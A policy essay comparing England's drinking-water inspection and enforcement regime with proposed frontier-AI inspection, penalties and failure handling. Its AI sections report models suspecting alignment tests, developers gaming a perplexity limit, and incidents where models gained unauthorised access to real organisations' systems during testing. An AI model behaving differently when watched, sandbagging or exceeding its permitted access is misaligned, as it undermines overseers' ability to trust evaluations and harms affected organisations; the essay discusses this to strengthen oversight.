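The Water Industry Act requires undertakers to supply "wholesome" water to homes and leaves ministers to define the word. Their 2016 regulations for England set limits on specific contaminants. A litre of tap water may contain at most 10 micrograms of lead, 50 milligrams of nitrate and 0.1 micrograms of most individual pesticides. A 100-millilitre sample must contain no *E. coli*, bacteria that indicate faecal contamination. A general rule also forbids any other contaminant at a level that could endanger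 health.

Companies take the samples themselves, at treatment works, storage reservoirs and customers' taps. The regulations set the number of samples, which rises with the number of people served or the volume of water supplied. The Drinking Water Inspectorate's *Drinking Water 2025* reports that 24 companies supply 59.74 million people in England through 2,111 zones, an average of about 28,000 people per zone. The companies carried out more than 3.5 million tests in 2025, roughly one for every 17 people.

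Inspectors can enter a company's premises, take their own samples and copy its records. The company must also tell them about events that could affect water quality. Under section 70 of the Act, supplying water unfit for human consumption is a crime unless the company can show that it took all reasonable steps and exercised due diligence. The Drinking Water Inspectorate's *Vision and Strategic Objectives* (2025) explains that the Chief Inspector directly holds the power to prosecute, so a prosecution does not need a minister's approval.

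In 2025, 99.97% of tests met the standard, according to the Drinking Water Inspectorate's *Chief Inspector's Annual Report 2025 England*. Of the 982 failures, 447 were related to customers' own plumbing. Companies reported 586 events, of which none were major, seven were serious and 241 turned out not to be significant. The Inspectorate carried out 39 audits, made 205 recommendations and served 109 enforcement notices. It had five companies in transformation programmes, its strongest response to repeated failure.

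Tests for some substances fail more often than average. Sixty of the 14,122 lead samples failed, a rate about 15 times the overall one, and the worst contained 562 micrograms per litre, 56 times the limit. The overall pass rate covers millions of tests, so it can stay near 100% even when a few households are drinking dangerous water.

The Inspectorate therefore also publishes a Compliance Risk Index, which gives more weight to failures that are more serious or affect more people. The Water Report's *Watchdog says England's drinking water is excellent but risk rises* (2024) reported that the industry's median score had more than doubled in two years, though the Inspectorate still called the water excellent. England's score improved in 2025.

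New hazards can enter the regulatory system before ministers set a legal limit. For PFAS, a large family of long-lasting industrial chemicals, the Inspectorate uses a guidance value of 0.1 micrograms per litre. Water companies ran more than 635,000 PFAS tests in 2025, and now also report the total for 48 named PFAS.

### Why sewage has a worse record

Parliament took monitoring duties away from the water authorities in 1989, but some of those duties later went to the companies that replaced the authorities. From about 2010, the companies took the official samples of their own treated sewage, an arrangement called operator self-monitoring.

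The Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee reported in November 2026 that water companies' compliance with a range of environmental measures had improved between 2011 and 2024. Yet the sector had failed for many years to reduce sewage pollution, and the committee took this as evidence that the rules themselves were flawed. Regulators checked whether companies followed procedures more than whether rivers became cleaner. They also let frequent small spills go unpunished, although the damage adds up. The committee wants companies' data to be independently verified and fully available to the public.

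Companies also test their own drinking water, so self-testing cannot be the whole explanation. One difference is that hazards in drinking water are easier to measure. Testing a glass of tap water measures the lead that the customer would have drunk. A storm overflow, which releases diluted sewage when rain fills the pipes, may run for an hour at night, and the damage depends on the river's flow. English companies finished fitting monitors to their overflows only in 2023, and most of these monitors record how long a spill lasts but not how much sewage it contains.

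More people outside the company can also notice problems with drinking water than with treated sewage. Customers in England contacted their companies 57,759 times in 2025 about the look, taste or smell of their water. Few people see what leaves a sewage works, so the official sample matters more and is easier to manipulate. In 2019 Ofwat found that Southern Water's staff had arranged for some treatment works to have no outflow when samples were due, partly by taking sewage away in tankers. This allowed the company to report better results without improving its treatment.

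Drinking water failures also usually cost less to fix than storm overflows. Most drinking water already meets the standard, so a company usually has to fix only a particular tank, pipe or treatment process. Controlling storm overflows means rebuilding a large part of the sewer network, which the government estimated in 2023 would cost about £60 billion by 2050. Independent inspectors would have exposed the overflow problem sooner, but customers would still have had to pay for the work.

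Because the two services differ in all these ways, we cannot tell from their records how much each difference contributed. Frontier AI looks more like sewage on measurement, because its hazards depend heavily on circumstances, and on cost, because a company that fails a test may have to hold back a product worth billions. Legislators can choose independence more easily than the other features.

### What would count as a sample?

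Testing water doesn't change its lead content, but an AI model can give different answers to the same question, and its behaviour also depends heavily on its instructions, its tools and the safeguards around it. An inspector would therefore need several kinds of evidence.

**Capability tests** measure what a model can do when its safeguards are off. In a "capture the flag" exercise, for example, a model tries to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. The closest water equivalent is testing a river before treatment. A bad result shows how much customers' safety depends on the treatment, not that customers are in danger.

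**Misuse tests** measure the safeguards. Testers pose as criminals, try known tricks and record how often the model helps. They should also send harmless requests, such as ones a biologist might make, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect safety score.

A more direct test of misuse is an uplift trial, which compares people who have the model with people who do not. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that "concerning results" in biological uplift trials were one reason for the company's strict safeguards (reply reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). But these trials are hard to run on a useful scale. Suppose 40 novices use a model for a harmless laboratory task that resembles a dangerous one, and 40 others work without it. Eight succeed with the model and four without. The model seems to have doubled the success rate, but the 95% confidence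 interval for the difference runs from about minus 5 to plus 25 percentage points, so the trial can't rule out that the model made no difference.

**Security audits** measure how hard it would be to steal the model or tamper with it. Auditors inspect the controls and pay skilled hackers to attack them. If the hackers fail, the company knows only that those people could not get in with the time and tools they had. Acting on security concerns can delay training. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model from November to January, partly to better secure its parameters.

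Incident reports show what has gone wrong in real use or during testing. They can reveal dangers that nobody thought to test for, but the number of reports depends on how hard a company looks. A company that searches ten million records and finds five incidents may be safer than one that searches a thousand and finds none. Every count should therefore come with the number of records searched and how they were searched.

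**Reliability figures** measure whether the service is available and whether it does ordinary work correctly. A promise of 99.9% availability allows 43 minutes of failure in a 30-day month, while 99% allows more than seven hours. Availability needs its own standard because good test results don't help customers who have no service. In 2025 and 2026, failures in South East Water's supply left thousands of people in Kent and Sussex without water.

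These measures should stay separate. If a regulator averaged them into a single score, excellent availability could offset weak protection against theft.

### Could one number limit capability?

The closest thing to a numerical limit for AI came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who suggested perplexity as a shared measure, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

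Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The tester gives the model a passage it has not seen and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. For a passage of N tokens with probabilities p1 to pN,

perplexity = exp(−(ln p1 + ln p2 + … + ln pN) / N)

Lower perplexity is better. If the model gives every correct token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If it gives each a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2.

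The measure is attractive because it is cheap, needs no human marking, and produces scores that tend to improve smoothly as developers train models with more data and computing power. Developers divide text into tokens differently, but testers can correct for that by measuring prediction per character.

But perplexity does not measure much of what makes a model useful or dangerous. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at solving problems without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A developer at the perplexity limit could therefore keep improving its model without breaching the limit.

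Developers could also game the measure easily. A developer could mix a model's predictions with random noise, giving the noise a 10% weight spread evenly over every possible token. This can raise perplexity by up to 11%, enough to bring a model back within a limit it had just passed. But the noise doesn't change which token ranks first, so a user who always takes the top choice gets the same answers.

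Limits on capability are easier to evade than limits on lead. A water company usually has to remove lead to get a better test result, whereas a developer can easily make a model perform badly to stay under a limit. An inspector could counter this by running the original parameters on a secure machine, but would still miss gains from reinforcement learning and better tools. Perplexity would be more useful as an alarm. A large improvement could trigger a full inspection, but a model with a small improvement would still have to undergo other tests.

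Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, was blunter and called OpenAI's proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh on the principle, but as Parekh (2026) points out in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, the proposal gives governments no role and includes no means of enforcement.

### When the checks mislead

The biggest difficulty is that a model may recognise a test. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts against its developers' intentions. When a model suspects a test, the result is much weaker evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use, even though the suspicion does not necessarily change its behaviour.

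Safety tests provide weaker evidence when a model suspects it is being tested. If 1,000 independent tests find no misbehaviour, a tester can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.3%, which is roughly three divided by the number of tests. If the model suspected a test in 960 of those runs and the tester counts only the other 40, the upper limit rises to 7.5%. It may be higher still, because the model could have recognised some of those 40 tests without mentioning it.

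Ofwat found much the same problem at Southern Water, where the sample did not represent ordinary operation. With AI, the problem can occur even if every employee is honest, and developers can also cause it by accident. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) warns that training may have taught models only to do well on alignment tests, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control.

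Outside reviewers have already found weaknesses in a company's safety case. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. That reason becomes weaker as models improve. The reviewers also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

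That review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication, although it removed nothing. METR, the reviewers' organisation, had much better access in November for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Five days later, in an amended share prospectus, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. In May, METR had reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the same risk and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion.

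Companies can also miss incidents in their own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test transcripts that found three cases of Claude gaining unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The search missed a batch of transcripts, and Anthropic found a fourth case while preparing records for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, but it relied on its own model, Claude, to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant.

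Government testers also make mistakes. In a cyber exercise run by the AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a flag from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. That is 21%, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be from 11% to 35%.

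The AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design before resuming most of its work around the start of October. Taking a water sample cannot contaminate a town's supply, so the water statute offers no model for such precautions.

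Finally, reports can arrive too late. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, but the Australian government learned of it only in September, according to the magazine Information Age. For about three months, nobody had told the portal's owner to look for damage or fix the weakness. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

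### What the law requires already

Three laws cover much of this ground, although none of them is British.

| Law | Main safety duties on frontier developers | State of the law |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test models, including by simulated attack; assess and reduce major risks; protect the model; report serious incidents | Duties began in August 2025, and the Act gave the European Commission power to enforce them from August 2026 |
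| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model; report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025, taking effect in January 2027 |

The European duties in the table apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is in this category. The Commission can evaluate a model itself if the developer's information is insufficient or if the Commission needs to investigate a serious risk. This power is the closest to a water inspector's, but the Act does not require the Commission to sample each model regularly.

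California relies more on disclosure. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) explains that SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices, makes them disclose the evidence and gives public bodies a role in checking it. The law is meant to produce information that later laws can use. Illinois has adopted a similar framework. The approach is a sensible response to uncertainty, but the checks depend on skilled evaluators and enough information about incidents, and Ziosi says California needs to strengthen both.

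One weakness of SB 53 is that it defines incidents narrowly. The definition mostly covers death, injury and catastrophic risk, along with some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A breach of a government portal with minor effects would probably fall outside it. Even if the developer had to report such a breach, the report would go to California, not Australia. The water rule is better because companies report widely and inspectors decide afterwards which events matter. About two fifths of the events reported in 2025 proved insignificant, but reviewing them is worthwhile because inspectors also hear about the serious ones early.

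### What an inspectorate would add

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed going much further than these laws. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they licensed, would test the models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Every frontier company would also give outside evaluators roughly the same access as its own employees.

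Under the same plan, a government could block a public release, internal use or a training run if the risk was unacceptable. Stanton reports that Amodei wants a defined administrative process for these decisions, so that they are not arbitrary or secret. Parekh describes the result as close to a "license to train". The Drinking Water Inspectorate has no power quite like this, because a water company has no reason to create dangerous water in private. A stolen or uncontrolled AI model can do harm before anyone sells it, so an AI inspectorate should be able to block training and internal use as well as release.

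The plan comes from the head of a leading developer, which is a reason for caution. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's first essay in September, Karpf (2026) observed that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Critics also questioned an earlier draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. According to Mowshowitz, Nathan Calvin objected that it seemed to set an enormously high bar for the government to block an AI system. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the bill better. The November plan is tougher, but the wording of a statute would matter more than the essay.

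A water-style inspectorate would add routine checks of the service customers receive, because a developer can change a model's instructions or safeguards the day after it passes pre-release testing. The inspectorate would also have a legal right of entry, so a company could not limit inspectors' access by contract or veto their findings. It would publish the same measures for each provider every year, so outsiders could compare providers over time.

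The water-utility model could not supply precise safety limits for AI straight away, because nobody can yet say what score on a virology test makes a model unsafe, whereas toxicologists can estimate how much lead is dangerous. Following the drinking-water regulations, the AI regulator could set firm limits where measurement is good, for instance on availability or incident-reporting times. It could use guidance values for newer tests, as the Inspectorate does for PFAS, and keep a general ban on serious danger for everything else.

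### An inspection, from sample to report

The following procedure would apply to each important new model and, at random times, to models already on sale. Permission would be granted to the provider as a company, so most models would not have to wait for separate approval. But if early results showed a large jump in a dangerous ability, the provider would have to delay wider release until the inspector finished stage five.

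1. **Choose the hazards.** The inspector publishes the types of test and the results that would cause concern, but keeps the questions secret. Some tests change every time.
   *Failure sign:* scores on familiar tests rise much faster than scores on new ones, which suggests that the developer has trained the model for the inspection.

2. **Take the sample.** The inspector obtains the model's parameters with and without safeguards, and records a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the files. Staff also buy ordinary accounts under other names.
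   *Failure sign:* the public service behaves differently from the sealed copy, or the provider treats the inspector's accounts differently from those of other customers.

3. **Run the tests safely.** The inspector isolates the model from the internet, gives it imitation versions of any outside systems it needs, and watches the tests as they run. A second person checks the isolation before the first run.
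   *Failure sign:* the model reaches a real system. The inspector stops the tests, warns the system's owner the same day and includes the failed runs in the results.

4. **Check that the results mean something.** The inspector counts how often the model appears to suspect a test, and compares those runs with the rest. Specialists also spend a fixed amount of time trying to get the best performance from the model, because a lazy test can make it look harmless.
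   *Failure sign:* the model suspects a test in most runs, or behaves better when it does. The inspector then reports the result as inconclusive, not as a pass.

5. **Compare the tests with real use.** The provider searches its logs by a method that the inspector has approved. The inspector repeats the search on a random sample, using a different company's model and human reviewers, and protects customers' identities. Staff can report problems to the inspector in confidence.
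   *Failure sign:* the inspector finds an incident that the provider missed, or customers have complained about something that does not appear in the provider's records.

6. **Decide what to do.** The provider has five working days to correct factual mistakes, but cannot change the conclusions. The inspector then clears the model, orders repairs and a new test, or refers it to the regulator for restriction or punishment. An immediate danger goes straight to the official with emergency powers.
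   *Failure sign:* the provider keeps promising repairs, and the same fault appears in the next model.

7. **Publish the report.** It gives the number of tests, the failures, the uncertainty and the harmless requests that the model refused. The inspector, not the company, decides which details are too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish, and lists the subject of each omission.
   *Failure sign:* the overall pass rate stays high while serious incidents increase, as could happen with lead in drinking water.

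Alongside these inspections, a provider should tell the inspector within 24 hours of discovering that its model has entered someone else's system without permission, however small the damage seems. It should warn the system's owner at the same time, whichever country the owner is in. The first report could be brief, with a fuller account due after, say, ten working days. Under this rule, Australia would have heard about the Medicare portal breach within a day of OpenAI discovering it.

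The procedure would not cover people who run open-weight models on their own machines. Water law has a similar gap. According to the Drinking Water Inspectorate, 818,213 people in England use private supplies, many of them wells and springs. Local authorities oversee these supplies, 3,119 of which had no risk assessment in 2025. An AI inspector could at least download each major open-weight model, test it and publish the results. Companies that host a model for customers could then be required to add safeguards, while people who run it themselves would get a warning.

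## Changing conditions, enforcing them and handling a failing provider

An inspector can publish a report on a dangerous model, but somebody else has to make the provider act on it. Under the Water Industry Act, the regulator can change a company's conditions, order it to comply, fine it, or ask a court to put an administrator in charge. Parliament designed these powers for companies whose technology changes slowly and whose service must not stop.

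### How conditions change

Section 13 of the original Act let the Director General change a condition with the company's agreement, after publishing the proposal and allowing at least 28 days for objections. If the company refused, the Director General could ask the Monopolies and Mergers Commission whether the company's conduct harmed the public interest and whether a new condition would help. If the Commission found both, the Director General had to change the conditions. Section 17 covers a rarer case, in which ministers change conditions as part of an order following a competition inquiry.

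The UK Parliament later gave the Commission the power to veto the regulator's wording. The periods for a change that the company opposes, including this step, add up as follows.

| Step | Without extensions | With every extension |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission investigates and reports | 6 months | 12 months |
| The minister sees the report before publication | 14 days | 14 days |
| The regulator gives notice of the change | 28 days | 28 days |
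| The Commission decides whether to veto it | 28 days | 42 days |
| **Total** | **About 8 months** | **Nearly 15 months** |

The Commission could report sooner, but if it used its veto, it had to write its own version and allow another 28 days for objections.

Suppose an AI regulator had started this procedure on 9 June 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. The new condition would have taken effect in mid-February 2027, or in September 2027 if the regulator had used every extension. Anthropic had released Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners as recently as April, and by November it had released Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting*. OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 Astra the same month. The condition would still have applied to the newer models, but the regulator would have written it to address the problems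 that existed in June.

Water companies in England can no longer refuse a change to their licence conditions. Utility Week, a trade magazine, recalls a "Section 13 debacle", a stand-off between Ofwat and the companies that the government had to intervene to resolve. The Environment Act 2021 removed the need for the companies' consent from January 2022. Ofwat must now give at least 42 days' notice, during which the minister can forbid the change, and then normally wait another 56 days after its decision. The two periods total 98 days, so a procedure that began on 9 June could have finished on 15 September. Weightmans' *The Environment Bill* notes that the old consent rule still applies to companies operating mainly in Wales.

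The company can appeal to the CMA but cannot veto the change. The Consumer Council for Water and any other water company materially affected by the change can also appeal. The CMA can overturn the change if Ofwat misjudged its duties, got the facts wrong, broke the law or the procedure, or chose wording that would not achieve its stated aim. It must decide within four months of giving permission to appeal, or five if there are special reasons. The loser normally pays the costs, which would be a bigger concern for a start-up than for OpenAI.

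The 2021 procedure is the better one to copy for AI, but 98 days is still too long for an urgent safety rule. Ofwat can shorten the wait only if it explains why an early start would not seriously harm any water company. That may be hard to show for AI, because most urgent safety rules would do the provider some harm. Legislation could let the AI regulator impose a temporary condition on five days' notice, for no more than 120 days, while the ordinary procedure runs. The provider could appeal immediately but would have to comply in the meantime.

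### Orders, promises and fines

Section 18 requires the regulator, with some exceptions, to make a final enforcement order if a company is breaking a condition or is likely to. The order tells the company what to do or stop doing, and the regulator must give at least 28 days' notice before making it. Under the 1991 text, the regulator could act against a likely future breach only if the company had already committed a similar one. Parliament has since dropped that requirement, and an AI statute should use the newer wording because a company's first breach might be catastrophic.

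If people might suffer harm before a final order is ready, the regulator can make a provisional order without notice. The provisional order lapses within three months unless the regulator confirms it, which requires 28 days' notice. The company has 42 days to challenge either kind of order in the High Court, but only on the grounds that the regulator exceeded its powers or broke the procedure in a way that seriously harmed the company. If the company disobeys an order, anyone who loses money as a result can sue it.

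The regulator need not make an order if the breach is trivial, if its general duties prevent it, or if the company has given a binding promise to put things right, which the Act calls an undertaking. South East Water's *Ofwat undertakings* describes one from July 2026. After interruptions to supply and breaches of its conditions, the company promised to spend £30.5 million on stronger supplies, smart meters and community relief, in place of a proposed £22.5 million fine. The fine would have gone to the government, so customers probably did better from the promise, provided the money paid for work the company would not have done anyway.

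Parliament added fines in 2005, and section 22A limits each one to 10% of the company's turnover. The regulator must publish the proposed amount and allow 21 days for objections. After the final decision, the company has at least 42 days to pay and can ask to pay in stages.

Thames Water, the largest company, provides a good example of how long this can take.

- **2021:** Ofwat opens an investigation into sewage treatment across the industry.
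- **28 May 2025:** Ofwat fines Thames Water £104.5 million over its wastewater business and £18.2 million over dividends.
- **20 August 2025:** The fines fall due, according to Katz (2025), in *Letter from Lord Katz to Baroness Blower 13 November 2025*. Thames Water asks for a payment plan, and Ofwat agrees.
- **By 30 September 2025:** Thames Water pays 20%, or £24.5 million.

According to Thames Water's *Investigations update*, the company must pay the other £98.2 million 30 days after it completes a financial restructuring, 30 days after it leaves special administration, or on 31 March 2030, whichever comes first. The government may therefore wait more than eight years from the start of the investigation for the last of the money. Severn Trent waited longer than Thames Water for a decision in the same investigation. Severn Trent's *Ofwat concludes wastewater investigation* reports that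 Ofwat found breaches but decided in July 2026 not to fine the company, partly because it had already invested in improvements.

There was a sensible reason to delay Thames Water's payments, since the company was short of money and needed to repair its network. But this means that a company can be in too much trouble to punish.

### Would a fine deter an AI company?

The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. At that rate, its yearly revenue would be $40 billion, so the largest possible fine under the water rule would be $4 billion. OpenAI loses that much about every five weeks, and its investors have kept covering the losses.

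A company might decide to risk even a $4 billion fine. If skipping a safety test brought in an extra $2 billion of profit, breaking the rule would be profitable on average whenever the chance of the full fine was below 50%. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, and a fine due several years later deters even less.

The definition of turnover matters more than the percentage. If 4% of OpenAI's revenue came from England and the statute counted only that, the maximum fine would drop to $160 million, less than a day and a half of the company's losses. A laboratory that had trained a dangerous model but sold nothing could not be fined at all. The maximum fine should therefore be 10% of worldwide revenue or of worldwide research spending, whichever is larger.

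Temporarily barring a frontier developer from releasing its next model may be a better penalty than a fine. A developer's lead lasts only months, so a 60-day ban could let rivals catch up or overtake it. Customers would keep the existing service, and investors could not pay to lift the ban. The regulator should reserve fines for breaches such as late reports, where a ban would be excessive.

A penalty can't deter a company from an accident it doesn't expect, so for the worst risks the regulator has to be able to stop the model beforehand.

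### Are enforcement orders fast enough?

Water regulators can already order a company to stop supplying water through part of its network. The Drinking Water Inspectorate's *Provisional Enforcement Order* bans Anglian Water from supplying drinking water through a 25.1-kilometre section of main. The company had repaired steel pipe with a coating that the Inspectorate had approved, but not for that kind of pipe, and had not completed the tests needed to show that the combination was safe. The ban, which the Inspectorate confirmed in March 2026, stays until the minister is satisfied that the company has complied with the rules.

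The burden of proof is the most useful part to copy. The Inspectorate only had to show that Anglian had not proved the coating safe, not that the coating would poison anyone. An AI regulator could likewise keep a model out of service until its provider explained why the model had entered someone else's computer system.

A provisional order can take effect the same day, which is quick enough for an emergency. But the regulator can make one only when a company is breaking a rule or is likely to. An AI provider might obey every condition and then discover that its model has a dangerous ability nobody had tested for. An AI statute therefore needs a separate power that lets the regulator act on danger without a breach.

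The order should also apply to every compute provider that hosts the model. If a water company refused to cooperate, its regulator would ask a court for an injunction. An AI regulator could do the same if a developer refused, but a cloud company could switch off the machines in minutes.

### When a water company fails

If an ordinary company runs out of money, its creditors can force it to close and sell its assets, but nobody can do that to a water company because people would lose their water. Under section 7, ministers can remove a bad company only if there is a successor and, normally, only if the old company consents or a condition allows the replacement.

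Special administration deals with this problem. The High Court appoints an administrator, who runs the company in place of its directors and must keep the water and sewerage services going until somebody rescues the company or takes over the business. Only the minister, or Ofwat with the minister's consent, can ask for a special administration order. The UK Parliament set out the grounds in section 24:

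- The company has seriously failed, or is likely to fail, in its main duty to maintain the water supply or sewerage system.
- It has seriously breached an enforcement order.
- It cannot pay its debts, or is likely to become unable to.
- A court would have good reason to close it down after an official investigation if it were an ordinary company.
- It will not cooperate with arrangements for a successor.

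Ministers updated the regime in 2024, partly by bringing into force provisions Parliament had passed in 2010. According to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Recent changes to the special administration regime for water companies*, they aimed to bring it closer to those for energy suppliers and investment banks. The administrator can now try to rescue the company as well as transfer its business. Clifford Chance's *Water Industry Companies Special Administration Regime* (2024) adds that the administrator can move the business into a new subsidiary, which may attract buyers, and investigate earlier deals that contributed to the company's problems. Government money spent during the administration can also have priority for repayment.

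If the government still makes a loss, a 2025 amendment lets ministers recover it by raising water bills at the failed company or at any other water company in England. Customers in Newcastle could therefore pay for a failure in London. This is possible because neither group can change supplier.

### Thames Water and the unused power

Thames Water has 16 million customers and has been in serious financial trouble since 2024, when its shareholders withdrew promised investment. Ofwat put it under closer supervision, but its net debt grew from £16.8 billion in March 2025 to £18.5 billion a year later. A group of its senior creditors, called London & Valley Water, wants to take it over.

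The negotiations went on throughout 2026.

- **March:** The creditors offer £3.35 billion of new equity, which is money invested in return for ownership. They would write off 30% of the company's Class A debt and all of its lower-ranking Class B debt.
- **July:** Conchie and Alencar (2026), in *Reynolds never met Thames Water investors before rejecting deal*, report that Emma Reynolds, then the environment secretary, left the meetings to officials. Later that month, Armstrong (2026), in *Burnham risks £2bn bill in Thames Water special administration*, reports that the prime minister is set to use special administration.
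- **18 September:** The Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (EFRA) Committee urges ministers to reject the creditors' proposals.
- **17 November:** Mortimer (2026), in *Zack Polanski Attacks Labour’s Water Industry Links*, describes a decision to shelve special administration. Polanski, the Green Party leader, suggests that Labour's ties to the industry explain it, but Labour MPs deny undue influence.
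- **1 December:** The creditors offer £3.5 billion of equity and a £6.4 billion write-off, about 40% of Class A debt, according to Reuters' *Thames Water’s creditors offer $4.58 billion in equity in rescue bid* (2026). The government would get a "golden share", which would let it veto certain decisions.

*Thames Water board recommends L&VW recapitalisation to Ofwat* (Wraight, 2026) reported on 2 December that the company's board supported the new plan. The plan was not binding, and Ofwat had yet to decide.

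At a court hearing on 13 January 2027, the judge will consider only whether to postpone debts due in 2027 until March 2028 (Wraight, 2026, *Thames Water signs support deal with creditors*). That would give the two sides more time to agree on a rescue.

The government has therefore had the power for years to put Thames Water into special administration but has not used it, partly because of legal doubt. The EFRA Committee's *Reject Thames Water investors* (2026) found the thresholds for special administration so vague that a case based on poor performance alone would risk a court battle, leaving insolvency as the only credible ground. Lawyers disagree about how strong the government's powers are. Good Law Project's *Thames Water* (2026) accused ministers of legal errors in their account of taking public control and called on Ofwat to correct those errors.

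Section 24 allows a case for special administration based on performance. But a failure no longer counts as a breach of the company's main duty if Ofwat accepts the company's promise to fix it and gives formal notice that it will not make an order. A regulator that prefers cooperation can therefore weaken its own case.

When a company becomes insolvent depends heavily on its creditors. The committee expected Thames Water to run out of money at the end of 2026, which would probably have forced ministers to act. If the creditors defer repayment for a year, they also delay the point at which the money runs out. They have a strong reason to defer, because they could lose much of their money in special administration.

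Armstrong estimated that special administration could cost taxpayers £2 billion, which ministers would have to find immediately even if a later sale or higher water bills repaid it. The power has never been used on a water company, so ministers can't be sure how using it would affect investment in the others. The committee wanted special administration to remain a last resort, but with clearer thresholds that would let a regulator act earlier.

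It also rejected relief from fines, which the creditors wanted in return for investing. Thames Water will probably incur more than £900 million in penalties over five years, leaving it with less money for the repairs that would prevent further penalties. The Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee called this a "doom loop" and, in its November report, recommended quicker intervention and a real threat of special administration, not ever-larger fines. That seems right, although the threat will be real only if companies believe ministers will pay for special administration.

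### If an AI provider ran out of money

A developer that depends on new investment could fail quickly if investors lost confidence. OpenAI's third-quarter loss works out at about $118 million a day. At that rate, the £2 billion (roughly $2.6 billion) that worried ministers over Thames Water would cover 22 days of losses. These losses do not mean that OpenAI is about to collapse.

An administrator could greatly reduce the losses by stopping research. OpenAI's revenue and loss imply costs of nearly $21 billion for the quarter. If a third of that went on serving customers, which is roughly the upper limit for the share of Anthropic's compute spending that does, the service would cost $7 billion and bring in $10 billion. The service could then cover its own costs, whereas a water company can't stop maintaining its pipes for long.

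This would not last because customers would leave for newer models. If revenue began at $3.33 billion a month and fell by 15% each month, while long-term computing contracts kept monthly costs at $2.33 billion, the service would start losing money in the fourth month. The administrator would therefore have weeks or months to find a buyer, whereas Thames Water has had years.

The administrator would also need several things that the provider must arrange in advance.

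| What the administrator needs | What could go wrong | What to arrange beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights (another name for its parameters) and its safeguards | A lender or unsuitable buyer takes control of them | A rule that only a company with a permission may acquire them |
| Computing contracts | The cloud company cancels or rents the machines to someone else | A clause that keeps enough machines available if the administrator pays |
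| Staff | Rivals hire the engineers within days | Bonuses for staying, and written instructions for running the service |
| Security | The company cuts its security team while the weights are still worth stealing | A protected budget that lasts until someone transfers or destroys the weights |
| Customer data | A buyer uses it for another purpose, or customers cannot get it back | Separate storage, tools for exporting it and limits on its sale |

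The EFRA Committee found that water regulators check the suitability of shareholders but not of creditors who may end up in control, and little is publicly known about the more than 100 members of Thames Water's creditor group. In AI, a lender with a claim over a model's weights could gain control of a dangerous technology if the developer missed a loan payment. The regulator should therefore approve any such lender before the developer signs the loan.

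The weights and most of the staff would probably also be in the United States, beyond the English court's reach and under the control of an American bankruptcy court. An administrator of the English subsidiary might control only an office and a list of customers. The regulator should therefore require each provider, as a condition of its permission, to arrange for a compute provider to keep serving its most dependent English customers for a fixed period if it fails. The American court might still object, so the regulator cannot rely on this arrangement alone.

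Recovering the government's losses would also be harder than in the water industry. If ministers added a charge to other AI providers' prices, customers could switch to a free open-weight model or a foreign service. It would be safer to make every large provider pay into a reserve while it is financially healthy.

### Keeping customers safe without keeping the model

One water supply can easily replace another, so the Act can treat a company's survival and its customers' supply as almost the same problem. AI customers need a different kind of protection. A hospital that uses a model to check prescriptions needs the checks to continue, but an older model, another provider or the hospital's own pharmacists could do them.

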